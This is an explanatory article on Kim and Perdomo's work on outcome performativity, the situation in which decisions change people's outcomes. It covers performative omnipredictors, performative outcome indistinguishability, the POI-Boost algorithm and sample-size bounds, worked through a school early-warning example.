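# Michael P. Kim and Juan Carlos Perdomo on making decisions when predictions change outcomes

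## The setting: predictions that change outcomes but not people's features

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that alter the thing they predict. Forecasts about people often do this, because somebody reads them and acts. The main example in Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023) is the early warning systems that American school districts use to raise graduation rates. A system uses a student's record to estimate how likely the student is to graduate, and the district directs help to students with low estimates. Suppose the system correctly identifies a student who is on course to drop out, the district assigns a tutor, and the student graduates. Anyone who then compares the forecast with the outcome will count it as an error.

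Michael P. Kim and Juan Carlos Perdomo were both at the University of California, Berkeley, when they released the paper in October 2022. They published it in the 2023 proceedings of the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and a learning algorithm.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives several other examples. A bank's estimate of a borrower's risk sets the interest rate, which changes the chance of default, and a teacher's high expectations can raise a pupil's performance. A prediction can make the predicted outcome either less or more likely, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) shows with two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted triggers follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission. A forecast that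 a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which results in the patient's death.

### The general framework and its two notions of success

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) began the mathematical theory in *Performative Prediction*. It starts from a decision rule h, a function that takes a person's features x and returns a decision ŷ. Kim and Perdomo call ŷ a prediction or a decision more or less interchangeably, since in their examples the score largely determines what happens to the person. Once an institution uses h, it observes pairs (x, y) of features and outcomes drawn from a distribution D(h). The distribution is written as a function of h because a different rule may produce different data. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(h) is the same for every h.

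A loss function ℓ(x, ŷ, y) scores each decision together with its outcome, lower being better. The performative risk of a rule is its expected loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(h) = E[ℓ(x, h(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to D(h).

The rule affects performative risk through both the loss and the distribution. A rule is performatively optimal if no rule in a chosen benchmark class H has lower performative risk. In practice, a rule only has to meet this condition up to a small error ε.

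Performative stability is a different condition, and in general neither property implies the other. A rule h is stable if it has the lowest loss in H on the fixed distribution D(h), ignoring the data that other rules would have produced. Perdomo notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) that the data a stable rule induces can never refute the belief that the rule is the best. An institution that retrains deploys a rule, collects new data, and fits a new rule, and it stops when it reaches a stable rule, because the fit then returns the rule already in use.

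Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable rules can be far from optimal, and there is no general limit on how far. But optimal rules are much harder to find. If D(h) can respond to h in any way, data gathered under one rule carry no information about any other, and the only sure method is to try every rule in H. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that even recognising an optimal rule is difficult. The data a rule induces are enough to confirm that it is stable, but confirming that it is optimal also requires knowing how well every other rule would do on the data it would induce itself.

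The 2020 framework assumes that similar rules lead to similar distributions, but that alone does not make the search easy. Miller and colleagues identified conditions on the loss and the shift under which performative risk is convex, so a learner who keeps reducing the risk cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Methods that predate Kim and Perdomo's paper needed demanding conditions of this kind. The effect of predictions had to be mild and highly structured, for instance linear, and the loss had to be smooth and strongly convex. These methods also optimised a single loss, fixed before training.

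### Forecasting and steering

In ordinary supervised learning, that last restriction is minor because nearly all the usual losses reward accuracy. When decisions change outcomes, losses can serve different purposes. The squared error (ŷ − y)² is a forecasting loss, which is small when the prediction matches the outcome. The loss 1 − y, where y = 1 means that the student graduates, is a steering loss. Its formula does not include the prediction, and it is small when the outcome is good.

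The same prediction can help one student and hurt another. Imagine a school that may flag a student as a likely dropout (ŷ = 0) or not (ŷ = 1), and two invented students, Ana and Ben. If the school flags Ana, it gives her a tutor, and her chances of graduating improve. If it flags Ben, it gives up on him, and his chances fall sharply.

| Student and decision | Chance of graduating | Expected (ŷ − y)² | Expected 1 − y |
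|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, flagged (ŷ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ana, not flagged (ŷ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben, flagged (ŷ = 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ben, not flagged (ŷ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Minimizing the forecasting loss means not flagging Ana, because a flag would prevent the bad outcome it predicts and so be wrong. It also means flagging Ben, because the flag would cause the bad outcome and so be right. Minimizing the steering loss means flagging Ana and not Ben.

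The difficulty remains with a finer scale of scores. If a student who receives score ŷ graduates with probability p, the expected squared error is (ŷ − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures how far the score is from the probability. The second shrinks as either graduation or dropout becomes more certain, so squared error favours decisions that make people predictable.

Stability helps little here. Under squared error, both decisions about Ben are stable. If he is flagged, 5 per cent of such students graduate, which supports the flag; if he is not, 80 per cent graduate, which supports leaving him unflagged. Retraining would therefore not change the decision, whichever it was. Under the steering loss, stability rules out nothing, because on any fixed set of data 1 − y is the same for every rule, and so every rule is stable.

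Most real objectives differ from both of these. A district that counts the cost of tutoring might use the loss 1 − y plus a cost c for each flag. It would then flag Ana only if c is below 0.20, the amount by which the flag raises her chance of graduating. The value of c may change with next year's budget, and a new superintendent may care about something else. Under the older formulations, each change of loss requires retraining from scratch.

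### Outcome performativity

Kim and Perdomo's remedy is to study a narrower setting, which they call outcome performativity, where a decision affects the outcome of the person who receives it but not the distribution of features. For example, an early-warning score may change whether a student graduates but cannot change the student's past test results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied the same setting at about the same time, and *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) credits them with introducing it.

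The data arise in three steps:

1. A person arrives, with features x that follow a fixed distribution D. The distribution is the same whatever rule is in use.
2. The decision-maker chooses ŷ from a finite set Ŷ, possibly on the basis of x.
3. The outcome y is 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ), and otherwise 0.

The function p*, or "Nature", gives the true probability of a positive outcome for every kind of person and every available decision. The second column of the table above shows some of these probabilities. Kim and Perdomo consider only outcomes of 0 or 1 and say that extending to larger ranges is possible but technical. They put no condition on the shape of p*, so a decision may have a large effect on one person, none on a second and the opposite of the intended effect on a third, and these effects need not vary smoothly from one person to the next.

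With twenty kinds of student and two decisions, there are 2²⁰ possible rules, a little over a million. In the general framework, each rule could produce its own unrelated distribution. Under outcome performativity, forty probabilities, one for each combination of student kind and decision, are enough to determine the performative risk of every rule, given the fixed distribution D.

If p* were known, finding the best rule would be simple arithmetic. For a person with features x, the expected loss of decision ŷ is

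p*(x, ŷ) · ℓ(x, ŷ, 1) + (1 − p*(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(x, ŷ, 0).

The best decision for each person is the ŷ on the list that makes this sum smallest. Kim and Perdomo write f*_ℓ for the rule that makes this choice for everyone. No other rule has a lower expected loss for any person. Since the mix of people does not depend on the rule, no other rule has a lower average loss either, so f*_ℓ is performatively optimal against any benchmark class. This argument holds only because D is fixed. If D changed with the rule, a rule that made the best decision for each kind of person might still have a high average loss, because it could attract more of the people for whom losses are high.

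The function p* does not depend on the loss, so it yields the best rule for forecasting, steering, steering with a penalty for each flag, and any other objective that is a function of x, ŷ and y.

### What the restriction leaves out

Kim and Perdomo say their framework does not cover strategic classification, the best-known case outside the setting. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might alter payment patterns, or a family might buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict school success. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe strategic classification and outcome performativity as complementary. The first lets the distribution of features change and usually holds the link from features to outcomes fixed, whereas the second does the reverse.

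The setting also leaves out spillovers, in which one person's outcome depends on decisions made about others. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road home from a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, the road jams. A driver's travel time therefore depends on what the app told everyone else, so it can't be written as a function of that driver's own x and ŷ. The survey applies the same point to the school example. A district has a limited number of tutors, and if flagging one student takes a tutor away from another, the second student's outcome depends on the first student's score. The example that motivates the paper therefore fits its assumptions only where there is enough help that students don't compete for it. This is a real limitation, because districts often want to rank students precisely when help is scarce.

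p* must also stay the same when the rule changes. The response to a score can depend only on the score and the person, not on anything else about the system that produced the score. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, give a hypothetical example where this fails. Modellers at an employment service quietly adjust their risk scores to steer caseworkers towards helping more women. The caseworkers notice the change, stop trusting the scores, and start to react differently to the same score. The danger of this is considerable when ŷ is a score that a person interprets. p* is much more likely to stay the same when ŷ is the intervention itself, such as a place on a course or an hour of tutoring.

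### Is this a new name for an old problem?

Outcome performativity can be written as a contextual bandit, a standard machine learning problem in which a learner sees a context, picks an action, and receives a reward for that action only. The features are the context, the decision is the action, and the negative of the loss is the reward. Kim and Perdomo accept this translation, but reply that most machine learning problems can be written this way and that doing so here hides what they want to study. A bandit learner receives a single number r(x, ŷ) that already incorporates the objective, whereas the same outcome can be used with many objectives.

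If a record shows that Ana was flagged and then graduated, it scores 1 under the forecasting loss, the worst possible value, and 0 under the steering loss, the best. Someone who kept the outcome can rescore the record for any new loss, which is impossible from the reward alone. Kim and Perdomo add that performative problems provide richer feedback than a bare reward and that algorithms can exploit it. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about performative prediction in general.

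The reply seems right, though it concerns what the formulation makes visible more than what it can express, since a bandit researcher could log outcomes too. The usual bandit problem gives no reason to look for a single model that works for a whole collection of losses, and the paper's results come from looking for one.

Causal inference is a closer match. There, a person has two potential outcomes for a binary treatment, Y⁰ without it and Y¹ with it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write their target as E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the expected outcome for a person with features x if one intervenes to set the prediction to ŷ. For outcomes of 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that Y = 1, which is the same function as p*.

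Zezulka and Genin build on this to object that the trouble comes from predicting the wrong quantity, not from performativity. They cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate only because hospitals had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so a doctor who relied on it to send them home would have endangered them. An ordinary forecast blends Y⁰ and Y¹ according to past practice. Zezulka and Genin argue that modellers should instead estimate each separately and let those responsible choose. They are also wary of steering, at least when modellers build one goal into the predictions, because people who disagree about that goal can then no longer use the predictions to settle their dispute.

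Much of this is compatible with Kim and Perdomo, who also object to fixing the goal in advance and whose p* is a table of potential outcomes. But Zezulka and Genin want accurate estimates of the counterfactuals themselves. Kim and Perdomo assume nothing about how complicated p* is, so it may be too complicated to learn from any feasible amount of data, or even to write down. They therefore pursue a weaker goal, a performative omnipredictor, which is a model that may be wrong about Nature in many places but still gives a near-optimal decision rule for every loss on a list.

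## One predictor for many objectives: the definition and the proof

A performative omnipredictor can make errors that don't affect the comparisons between decision rules. To make this precise, Kim and Perdomo borrow two ideas from ordinary supervised learning, where predictions don't affect outcomes. They use omniprediction to define what the model must achieve, and outcome indistinguishability as a way to achieve it.

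### Two ideas from supervised learning

The need to retrain for each new loss also arises in supervised learning, and it is the starting point of *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021). One of the paper's examples is a test for an infectious disease. Whether someone may go out for a stroll or work in a nursing home depends in both cases on whether they are infected, but mistakes in the two decisions have very different consequences. A yes-or-no classifier trained for the stroll decision does not contain enough information to make the nursing home decision.

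The true probability of infection would be enough for both. If an outcome has probability p, we can calculate the best action under any loss from p. The best forecast is p itself under squared error, and under absolute error it is 1 if p is at least one half and 0 otherwise. But learning everyone's true probability from samples is impossible in general. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can be used instead. For any loss in a collection, we can treat its outputs as true probabilities and do almost as well as the best rule in a benchmark class, without returning to the data when the loss changes.

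Gopalan and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn such a predictor for all convex losses that meet a mild smoothness condition. Their proof relies on multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within many groups as well as overall. They also showed that multicalibration may not be enough for non-convex losses.

Outcome indistinguishability came from a different question. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues asked what it can mean to give one patient a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years, when that patient will either survive or not. They use the predictor to simulate an outcome for each real patient, by tossing a coin weighted by the predicted probability. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every test in a chosen collection gives a positive result equally often on simulated and real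 records, up to an error ε.

They compare the tests to a medical board that audits the predictor by reading patients' files. In the mildest version, the board sees only the files and the outcomes. Stricter versions add, in turn, the prediction for each patient, the ability to query the predictor about other patients, and the predictor's code.

A predictor can pass such an audit while being wrong about everyone. Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test in the collection can tell the two groups apart. A prediction of 1/2 is then off by 1/2 for every patient, but the tests cannot distinguish the simulated files from the real ones. The usefulness of the property therefore depends on the choice of tests.

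Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, built their tests from the losses. In the simulated world, the predictor's outputs are the true probabilities by construction, so the actions based on them are optimal there. If average losses are nearly the same in both worlds, those actions must be nearly optimal in the real one too. The argument doesn't need convex losses. Kim co-wrote both papers on indistinguishability, and the performative result extends this argument to a setting where actions affect outcomes.

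### What changes when decisions affect outcomes

In supervised learning, each person has one probability p*(x) that decisions can't change, so losses differ only in which action is best given that probability. Under outcome performativity, the choice of action also determines the probability, and losses can favor opposite outcomes. For example, a collection may contain both the steering loss 1 − y, which is low when the student graduates, and its opposite, y, which is low when the student doesn't.

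The problem is also circular, because the outcomes used to judge a predictor depend on decisions based on its predictions. Those decisions also depend on the loss, which someone may choose only after the predictor is finished. So an analyst has no single set of outcomes for fitting a standard predictor.

Kim and Perdomo get around this by making the decision an input. Their model p̃(x, ŷ) estimates Nature's p*(x, ŷ). For each loss ℓ, replacing p* with p̃ in the definition of the ideal rule f*_ℓ gives a decision rule f̃_ℓ.

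The model is a performative omnipredictor for a collection of losses L, a benchmark class H and an error ε if, for every ℓ in L and every h in H,

PR_ℓ(f̃_ℓ) ≤ PR_ℓ(h) + ε,

where PR_ℓ is the performative risk under the loss ℓ.

The name may mislead, because p̃ models how outcomes respond to decisions, and nobody receives its output as a forecast. It holds one number for each decision a person might receive. For Ana, these might be the earlier 0.80 with a flag and 0.60 without, though only one of the two situations will occur. The school acts on the decision f̃_ℓ(x). Showing a counsellor the figure 0.80 along with the flag would be a different intervention from the flag alone, and p̃ would cover it only if Ŷ included it as a decision.

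Opposed losses then cause no contradiction. Ana's two numbers support flagging her under 1 − y and leaving her unflagged under y.

### An example with opposite goals

In an example that Kim and Perdomo use, each person has a single feature x, which is either 1 or −1, and the decision ŷ is also either 1 or −1. Nature is

p*(x, ŷ) = 1/2 + βxŷ.

With β = 0.25, outcome 1 has probability 0.75 when the decision equals the feature and 0.25 when it doesn't. Suppose that half of the people have x = 1. To steer towards outcome 1, the best rule is ŷ = x, which has an average loss of 0.25 under 1 − y. To steer towards outcome 0, the best rule is ŷ = −x, which has an average loss of 0.25 under y. Using either rule for the other goal raises the loss to 0.75, and giving everyone the same decision results in a loss of 0.50 for both goals. No single rule achieves a low loss for both goals, but anyone who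 has the function p* can derive the best rule for each.

Suppose an analyst has plenty of data in which a coin toss assigned the decisions. The analyst fits a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate probabilities, with a constant, a coefficient for x and a coefficient for ŷ. Among people with x = 1, half received the matching decision and half the opposite one, so half of them had outcome 1. The same is true of people with x = −1, of those who received ŷ = 1 and of those who received ŷ = −1. Neither variable alone helps predict the outcome, so the best fit sets every coefficient to zero and the regression returns 0.5 for every combination of x and ŷ. The two decisions then have equal expected loss under either goal, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. More data would not help, because no regression of this form can do better than predicting 0.5 everywhere.

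Adding an interaction term, the product xŷ with its own coefficient, would let the regression recover p* exactly in this example. But the analyst would have to know to include it. If people had two features and the response depended on the product x₁x₂ŷ, a regression with a term for every pair of variables would again return 0.5 for everyone. With many features, there are too many products to include them all.

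### Two conditions and a three-line proof

A good criterion should reject the constant model without requiring full knowledge of p*. Let M_ℓ(f) stand for the model's estimate of a rule's loss, that is, the average loss that the rule f would have if outcomes followed p̃:

M_ℓ(f) = E[p̃(x, f(x)) · ℓ(x, f(x), 1) + (1 − p̃(x, f(x))) · ℓ(x, f(x), 0)].

The performative risk PR_ℓ(f) is the same expression with p* in place of p̃. Performative outcome indistinguishability, or performative OI, requires the model to estimate correctly the loss of every rule in the benchmark class:

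|M_ℓ(h) − PR_ℓ(h)| ≤ ε for every ℓ in L and every h in H.

Performative decision OI requires correct estimates for the rules read off from the model itself:

|M_ℓ(f̃_ℓ) − PR_ℓ(f̃_ℓ)| ≤ ε for every ℓ in L.

Both conditions concern averages over the population, so errors about individuals may cancel. They also ignore any part of a loss that does not depend on the outcome. For any rule f, a little algebra gives

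M_ℓ(f) − PR_ℓ(f) = E[(ℓ(x, f(x), 1) − ℓ(x, f(x), 0)) · (p̃(x, f(x)) − p*(x, f(x)))].

The district's loss is 1 − y plus a cost c for each flag. The cost is the same whether or not the student graduates, so it cancels in the first bracket. A model that meets performative OI for 1 − y therefore meets it for every value of c. Meeting decision OI for one value of c doesn't guarantee meeting it for others, because the rule f̃_ℓ changes as c increases.

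Kim and Perdomo prove that a model which meets both conditions with error ε is a performative omnipredictor with error 2ε. For any loss ℓ in L and any rule h in H, the proof runs:

1. PR_ℓ(f̃_ℓ) ≤ M_ℓ(f̃_ℓ) + ε
2. M_ℓ(f̃_ℓ) + ε ≤ M_ℓ(h) + ε
3. M_ℓ(h) + ε ≤ PR_ℓ(h) + 2ε

Line 1 follows from decision OI. Line 2 holds because, by definition, f̃_ℓ gives each person the decision with the lowest expected loss under p̃, so no rule can have a lower average loss under p̃. Line 3 follows from performative OI. If ε is 0.01 and the loss is 1 − y, the district's dropout rate will be at most two percentage points higher than under the best rule in H.

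The proof does not use the shape of the losses or of p*, so the result does not require the smooth, strongly convex losses and mild effects that earlier methods needed. It does use the fixed distribution of features, because all three lines of the proof average over the same people.

The proof also uses only half of each condition. The model must not be too optimistic about its own rule or too pessimistic about the benchmark rules, but errors in the other direction would do no harm. In the supervised setting, Gopalan and colleagues showed in their paper on loss minimization that a predictor can be an omnipredictor without satisfying their version of indistinguishability.

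### Why the proof needs both conditions

Either condition can hold while the other fails, as two bad models of the ±1 example show. The table lists both models next to Nature, with the rule one would derive from each to steer towards outcome 1.

| Model p̃(x, ŷ) | Rule read off for the loss 1 − y | Model's estimate of the rule's loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 0.25xŷ (Nature) | ŷ = x | 0.25 | 0.25 |
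| 1/2 (the logistic regression) | ŷ = 1, if ties go to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 − 0.25xŷ | ŷ = −x | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The constant model passes decision OI. Under the model, both decisions have the same expected loss for everyone, and if ties go to ŷ = 1, the resulting rule has a loss of 0.50, which matches the model's estimate. But the rule ŷ = x would have a loss of only 0.25. The model's estimate for that rule is also 0.50, so the model fails performative OI if ŷ = x is in the benchmark class.

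The model in the last row gets the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose that H contains only the two rules that give everyone the same decision. The model correctly estimates that both have a loss of 0.50, so it passes performative OI. Yet the rule derived from the model has an actual loss of 0.75, worse than either rule in H. Optimizing over a model's estimates carries this risk in general, because it tends to select decisions for which the model is too optimistic. The resulting rule usually lies outside H, where performative OI does not constrain the model's estimates, so decision OI is needed to rule out the error. If H contained every possible rule, performative OI would be enough, but the model would then have to be right about an enormous number of rules.

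The same example shows a weakness in the definition. If the benchmark class H contains only the two constant rules, the logistic regression meets both conditions exactly, so it counts as a performative omnipredictor with zero error even though it captures none of the differences between people. The strength of the guarantee depends on H, so a district that suspects its interventions help some students and harm others must include rules in H that treat those students differently.

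### How large the model has to be

Since p* meets both conditions with no error, a performative omnipredictor always exists. The important question is whether a manageable one exists, because p* itself can be very large. With thirty yes-or-no features and two decisions, a full table of p* would have more than two billion entries.

Kim and Perdomo prove that a much smaller model is enough. Its size, roughly the number of elementary operations needed to compute one of its values, depends on the complexity of the losses and the benchmark rules, the number of decisions, and 1/ε², but not on the complexity of Nature. Greater accuracy still requires a much larger model, since cutting ε to a tenth multiplies 1/ε² by a hundred. Nature's complexity does not affect the size because one can build p̃ by starting from a crude guess and correcting one failed test at a time. Each correction moves the model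 closer to p*, so only a limited number are needed.

Dwork and colleagues proved a similar bound for supervised learning. If circuits of size s can carry out the tests, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can pass them. But when they allowed tests to query the predictor about any other individual, their bound became far worse, with 1/ε² in the exponent.

Decision OI avoids this problem, even though finding the decision that f̃_ℓ assigns to someone requires querying the model about decisions the person did not receive. All of these queries concern the same person, and there are only as many as there are decisions in Ŷ. This is why |Ŷ| appears in the bound and why the dependence on 1/ε² can stay out of the exponent.

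### When the mix of people changes

A district that trains a model this year will want to use it next year, when its students may be different. p*(x, ŷ) is conditional on x, so it stays the same if only the mix of students changes. The model p̃ is less robust because its estimates are right on average over the original students, and errors that cancelled in that population may not cancel in another.

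Kim, Kern and colleagues studied the supervised version of this problem in *Universal adaptability* (2022). One hospital collects data, and other hospitals want estimates for their own patients. The usual method, propensity scoring, measures how each new hospital's patients differ from the original ones and reweights the data to match, so every hospital needs its own calculation. The paper shows that a single predictor can compete with this method at all the hospitals, provided it is trained in advance to handle a suitable class of weights. The result assumes that features relate to outcomes in the same way at every hospital.

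Kim and Perdomo show that the same property holds in the performative setting. Suppose half of the original students live in towns and half in the countryside, and next year the shares will be 20 and 80 per cent. The importance weight ω(x) is the new share divided by the old one, so it is 0.4 for a student in town and 1.6 for one in the countryside. The average of ω(x) · ℓ over the original students equals the average of ℓ over next year's. So if the weighted loss is in the collection L when the analyst trains the model, the guarantee extends to next year's students. The decision rule stays the same, because a weight that depends only on x scales a person's losses equally for every decision and so doesn't change which decision is best.

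The analyst can list many such shifts without knowing which will happen, but extreme ones are hard to cover. A group that grows from 1 per cent of the population to half of it gets a weight of 50, so any error in the model's estimates for that group counts fifty times as much. No weight can account for a kind of student who is missing from the original population.

The guarantee covers only shifts that come from outside, such as a redrawn district boundary, and not shifts that the predictions cause, as in strategic classification. Importance weights let one compare the model's rule and a benchmark rule on the same new population. But if each rule attracts its own population, performative optimality requires evaluating each rule on the people it attracts, which is impossible using the same weights for both rules.

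*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) allows both features and outcomes to respond to predictions, in an online setting where cases arrive one after another. But its guarantee compares rules on the sequence of cases that actually occurred, so it is a form of performative stability. The paper leaves online performative omniprediction as an open problem.

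## Learning the predictor from a randomised trial

Small performative omnipredictors exist, and a school district can find one with Kim and Perdomo's algorithm POI-Boost, named after performative outcome indistinguishability. The algorithm uses tests that compare modelled losses with true ones, and it corrects one failed test at a time. It is easiest to explain by first assuming that someone can look up the true loss of any rule, and then showing how to estimate that loss from data.

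### The algorithm

The model starts with p̃(x, ŷ) = 1/2 for every person and every decision. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Search for a loss ℓ and a rule h for which the model's estimate M_ℓ(h) differs from the true loss PR_ℓ(h) by at least ε. The search pairs every loss in L with every rule in H, which tests performative OI. It also pairs each loss with the rule f̃_ℓ that the current model gives for it, which tests decision OI.
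2. If the search finds such a pair, shift the model's probabilities for the decisions that h picks, and begin a new round.
3. If it finds none, stop and return the model.

The returned model meets both conditions with error ε, so it is a performative omnipredictor with error 2ε.

Write err for M_ℓ(h) − PR_ℓ(h), and suppose that all losses lie between 0 and ℓmax. For every x, the update changes the prediction for the decision ŷ = h(x):

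p̃(x, ŷ) ← p̃(x, ŷ) − η · (ℓ(x, ŷ, 1) − ℓ(x, ŷ, 0)), where η = ε · sign(err) / ℓmax².

If the result falls below 0 or above 1, the algorithm moves it back to 0 or 1. Predictions for decisions that h does not pick do not change. Under the steering loss 1 − y, the bracket equals −1. If the model overestimates the loss of h, err is positive, and the update raises the predicted chance of graduating by ε for the decisions that h picks.

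The preprint gives the step size as −ε · sign(err) / ℓmax, and Perdomo's 2023 dissertation repeats it. This must be a misprint, because the minus sign would move the model away from the truth, and dividing by ℓmax instead of its square can make the steps too long when losses are large. The proof works with the step size given here.

To show that the algorithm stops, Kim and Perdomo track the squared distance between the model and Nature, summed over decisions and averaged over people:

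Φ = E[Σ_ŷ (p̃(x, ŷ) − p*(x, ŷ))²].

Nobody can compute Φ without knowing p*, but only the proof uses it. An update changes Φ by at most

−2η · err + η² · ℓmax².

The first term is the progress from moving in the right direction, and the second is the most that the length of the step can add to Φ. If a prediction leaves [0, 1], moving it back to the nearest endpoint never increases Φ, because p* lies in that interval. Since |err| is at least ε, substituting the value of η shows that each update lowers Φ by at least ε²/ℓmax². Φ is always between 0 and |Ŷ|, so the algorithm makes at most |Ŷ|ℓmax²/ε² updates. This bound does not depend on the number of losses or rules. It is four times larger than necessary, because a model that starts at 1/2 is initially off by at most 1/2, so Φ starts at |Ŷ|/4 or less.

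### A run on the ±1 example

In the earlier example with β = 0.25, outcome 1 has probability 0.75 when the decision equals the feature and 0.25 when it does not. Let the losses be 1 − y and y, let H contain the rules ŷ = x and ŷ = −x, and let ε = 0.1. The table shows one possible run, with all losses measured by 1 − y.

| Update | Rule that fails the test | Modelled loss | True loss | New p̃ where ŷ = x | New p̃ where ŷ = −x |
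|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ŷ = x | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ŷ = x | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | ŷ = −x | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | ŷ = −x | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

After the fourth update, the model is off by only 0.05 for either rule, so the algorithm stops. The bound allowed up to 200 updates. The final probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, are still wrong, but the model's decision rules are correct: ŷ = x to steer towards outcome 1 and ŷ = −x to steer towards outcome 0.

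The final model, 1/2 + 0.2xŷ, contains the interaction between feature and decision that the logistic regression missed. Nobody had to add that term by hand, because H already includes the rule ŷ = x, which links the two.

### Keeping the model small

The finished model is a starting guess followed by a list of updates, each with its rule, loss and step. To make predictions for a new person, a computer works through the list in order. This can be slow when updates use a rule f̃_ℓ, which is derived from the model as it stood at that round. To find the decision this rule picks, the computer needs the earlier model's prediction for every decision in Ŷ. If it calls the earlier model once for each decision, and each call leads to |Ŷ| further calls, the number of calls is multiplied by |Ŷ| with every such round. Two decisions and 200 such rounds would take 2²⁰⁰ calls.

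Kim and Perdomo avoid this by treating the predictions for all decisions as one vector. The computer stores the person's current vector, reads off the decision that f̃_ℓ would pick, adjusts the matching entry, and goes on to the next update without recomputing any earlier model. Each update adds a limited amount of work, so the model's size grows in proportion to the number of updates instead of exponentially.

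### One trial for every rule

In practice nobody can look up a rule's true loss. A district could measure it by using the rule for a while, but it would need a new group of students for each rule in H. Kim and Perdomo instead assume data from a randomised trial in which chance alone picks each person's decision, with every decision in Ŷ equally likely. For any rule h, the trial data then satisfy

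PR_ℓ(h) = |Ŷ| · E[ℓ(x, ŷ, y) · 1{h(x) = ŷ}],

where 1{h(x) = ŷ} is 1 if the trial happened to give the person the decision that h would have given, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability of the decision that a person received, here 1/|Ŷ|, and each matching record counts for one divided by that probability.

Suppose a district tosses a coin to decide whether to flag each of 1,000 students, and wants to estimate the dropout rate under a rule that flags only those with poor attendance. The coin toss matches the rule's decision for about 500 students. If 150 of these drop out, the estimated dropout rate under the rule is 2 × 150/1,000, or 30 per cent. The district can use the same records to evaluate any other rule, because with two possible decisions, each record matches half of all possible rules.

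The method also works when decisions are not equally likely, provided that the analyst knows the probabilities and everyone has some chance of receiving each decision. But when some probabilities are very small, a few unusual cases can distort the result. If only one student in twenty gets a tutor, for example, each tutored student counts for twenty in the calculation. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) identifies such small probabilities as a main source of high variance in estimates of this kind.

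Kim and Perdomo show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all rules in H and all losses in L are within ε of the truth at once if the number of records is at least

2ℓmax²|Ŷ|² · log(2|H||L|/δ) / ε².

With two decisions, a million rules, ten losses between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 63,400 records. A quarter as many would be enough under Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound on the error of an average that the proof uses. By the same inequality, a district that deployed every rule separately would need nearly 4,000 students for each rule, or about four billion in all.

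The number of rules matters so little because the formula depends on its logarithm. With a trillion rules instead of a million, the formula gives about 107,600 records. The number of decisions matters much more, and having ten instead of two would multiply the required number of records by 25.

### Searching through the rules

Even with enough data to evaluate a million rules, checking each one may take too long, and realistic classes of rules are far larger. Kim and Perdomo therefore turn the search into cost-sensitive classification, a standard problem in which a learner assigns each case a label and different mistakes carry different penalties.

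The classes are the decisions. For each record in the trial, the algorithm uses the current model to simulate an outcome for the same person and decision. The cost of that decision is the loss under the simulated outcome minus the loss under the real one, and all other decisions cost zero. Suppose the trial flagged a student who graduated, but the simulated outcome is dropping out. Under the loss 1 − y, flagging this student costs 1 and not flagging costs 0. A rule's average cost, multiplied by |Ŷ|, equals err, the gap between its modelled and true loss. The model may overstate or understate the loss, so to find a rule that fails the test, the algorithm runs the learner twice for each loss, once with the signs of the costs reversed.

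The learner only has to return a rule with a substantial gap whenever a rule with a larger gap exists, so it need not find the worst failure. Even so, Kim and Perdomo acknowledge that cost-sensitive classification is computationally hard in the worst case, though they add that existing methods often solve it well in practice. The guarantee depends on the learner succeeding. If it misses a rule that fails, the algorithm stops too early, and its output does not show the mistake.

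### Why the whole procedure needs much more data

One set of trial records is enough to test the rules in H in every round. The rules' true losses do not change when the model does, and the analyst can recalculate their modelled losses from people's features alone.

The rules f̃_ℓ are different because they change with the model, and earlier data have already shaped the model. Testing them on the same records would be like grading students on questions they have already seen. Kim and Perdomo's analysis therefore uses new trial records in every round. Up to |Ŷ|ℓmax²/ε² rounds, each with a number of records proportional to 1/ε², make a total of order

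ℓmax⁴|Ŷ|³/ε⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. With the figures used above, the bound allows 800 rounds of about 40,600 records each, roughly 32 million in all. Starting from the smaller initial distance and using Hoeffding's inequality without the spare factor would reduce this to about 2 million. An actual run may also stop much sooner, as the ±1 example did. But ε = 0.05 guarantees only that the dropout rate will be within ten percentage points of the best rule in H. Bringing that down to two points would multiply the total by 625, which puts the worst-case guarantee beyond any school district.

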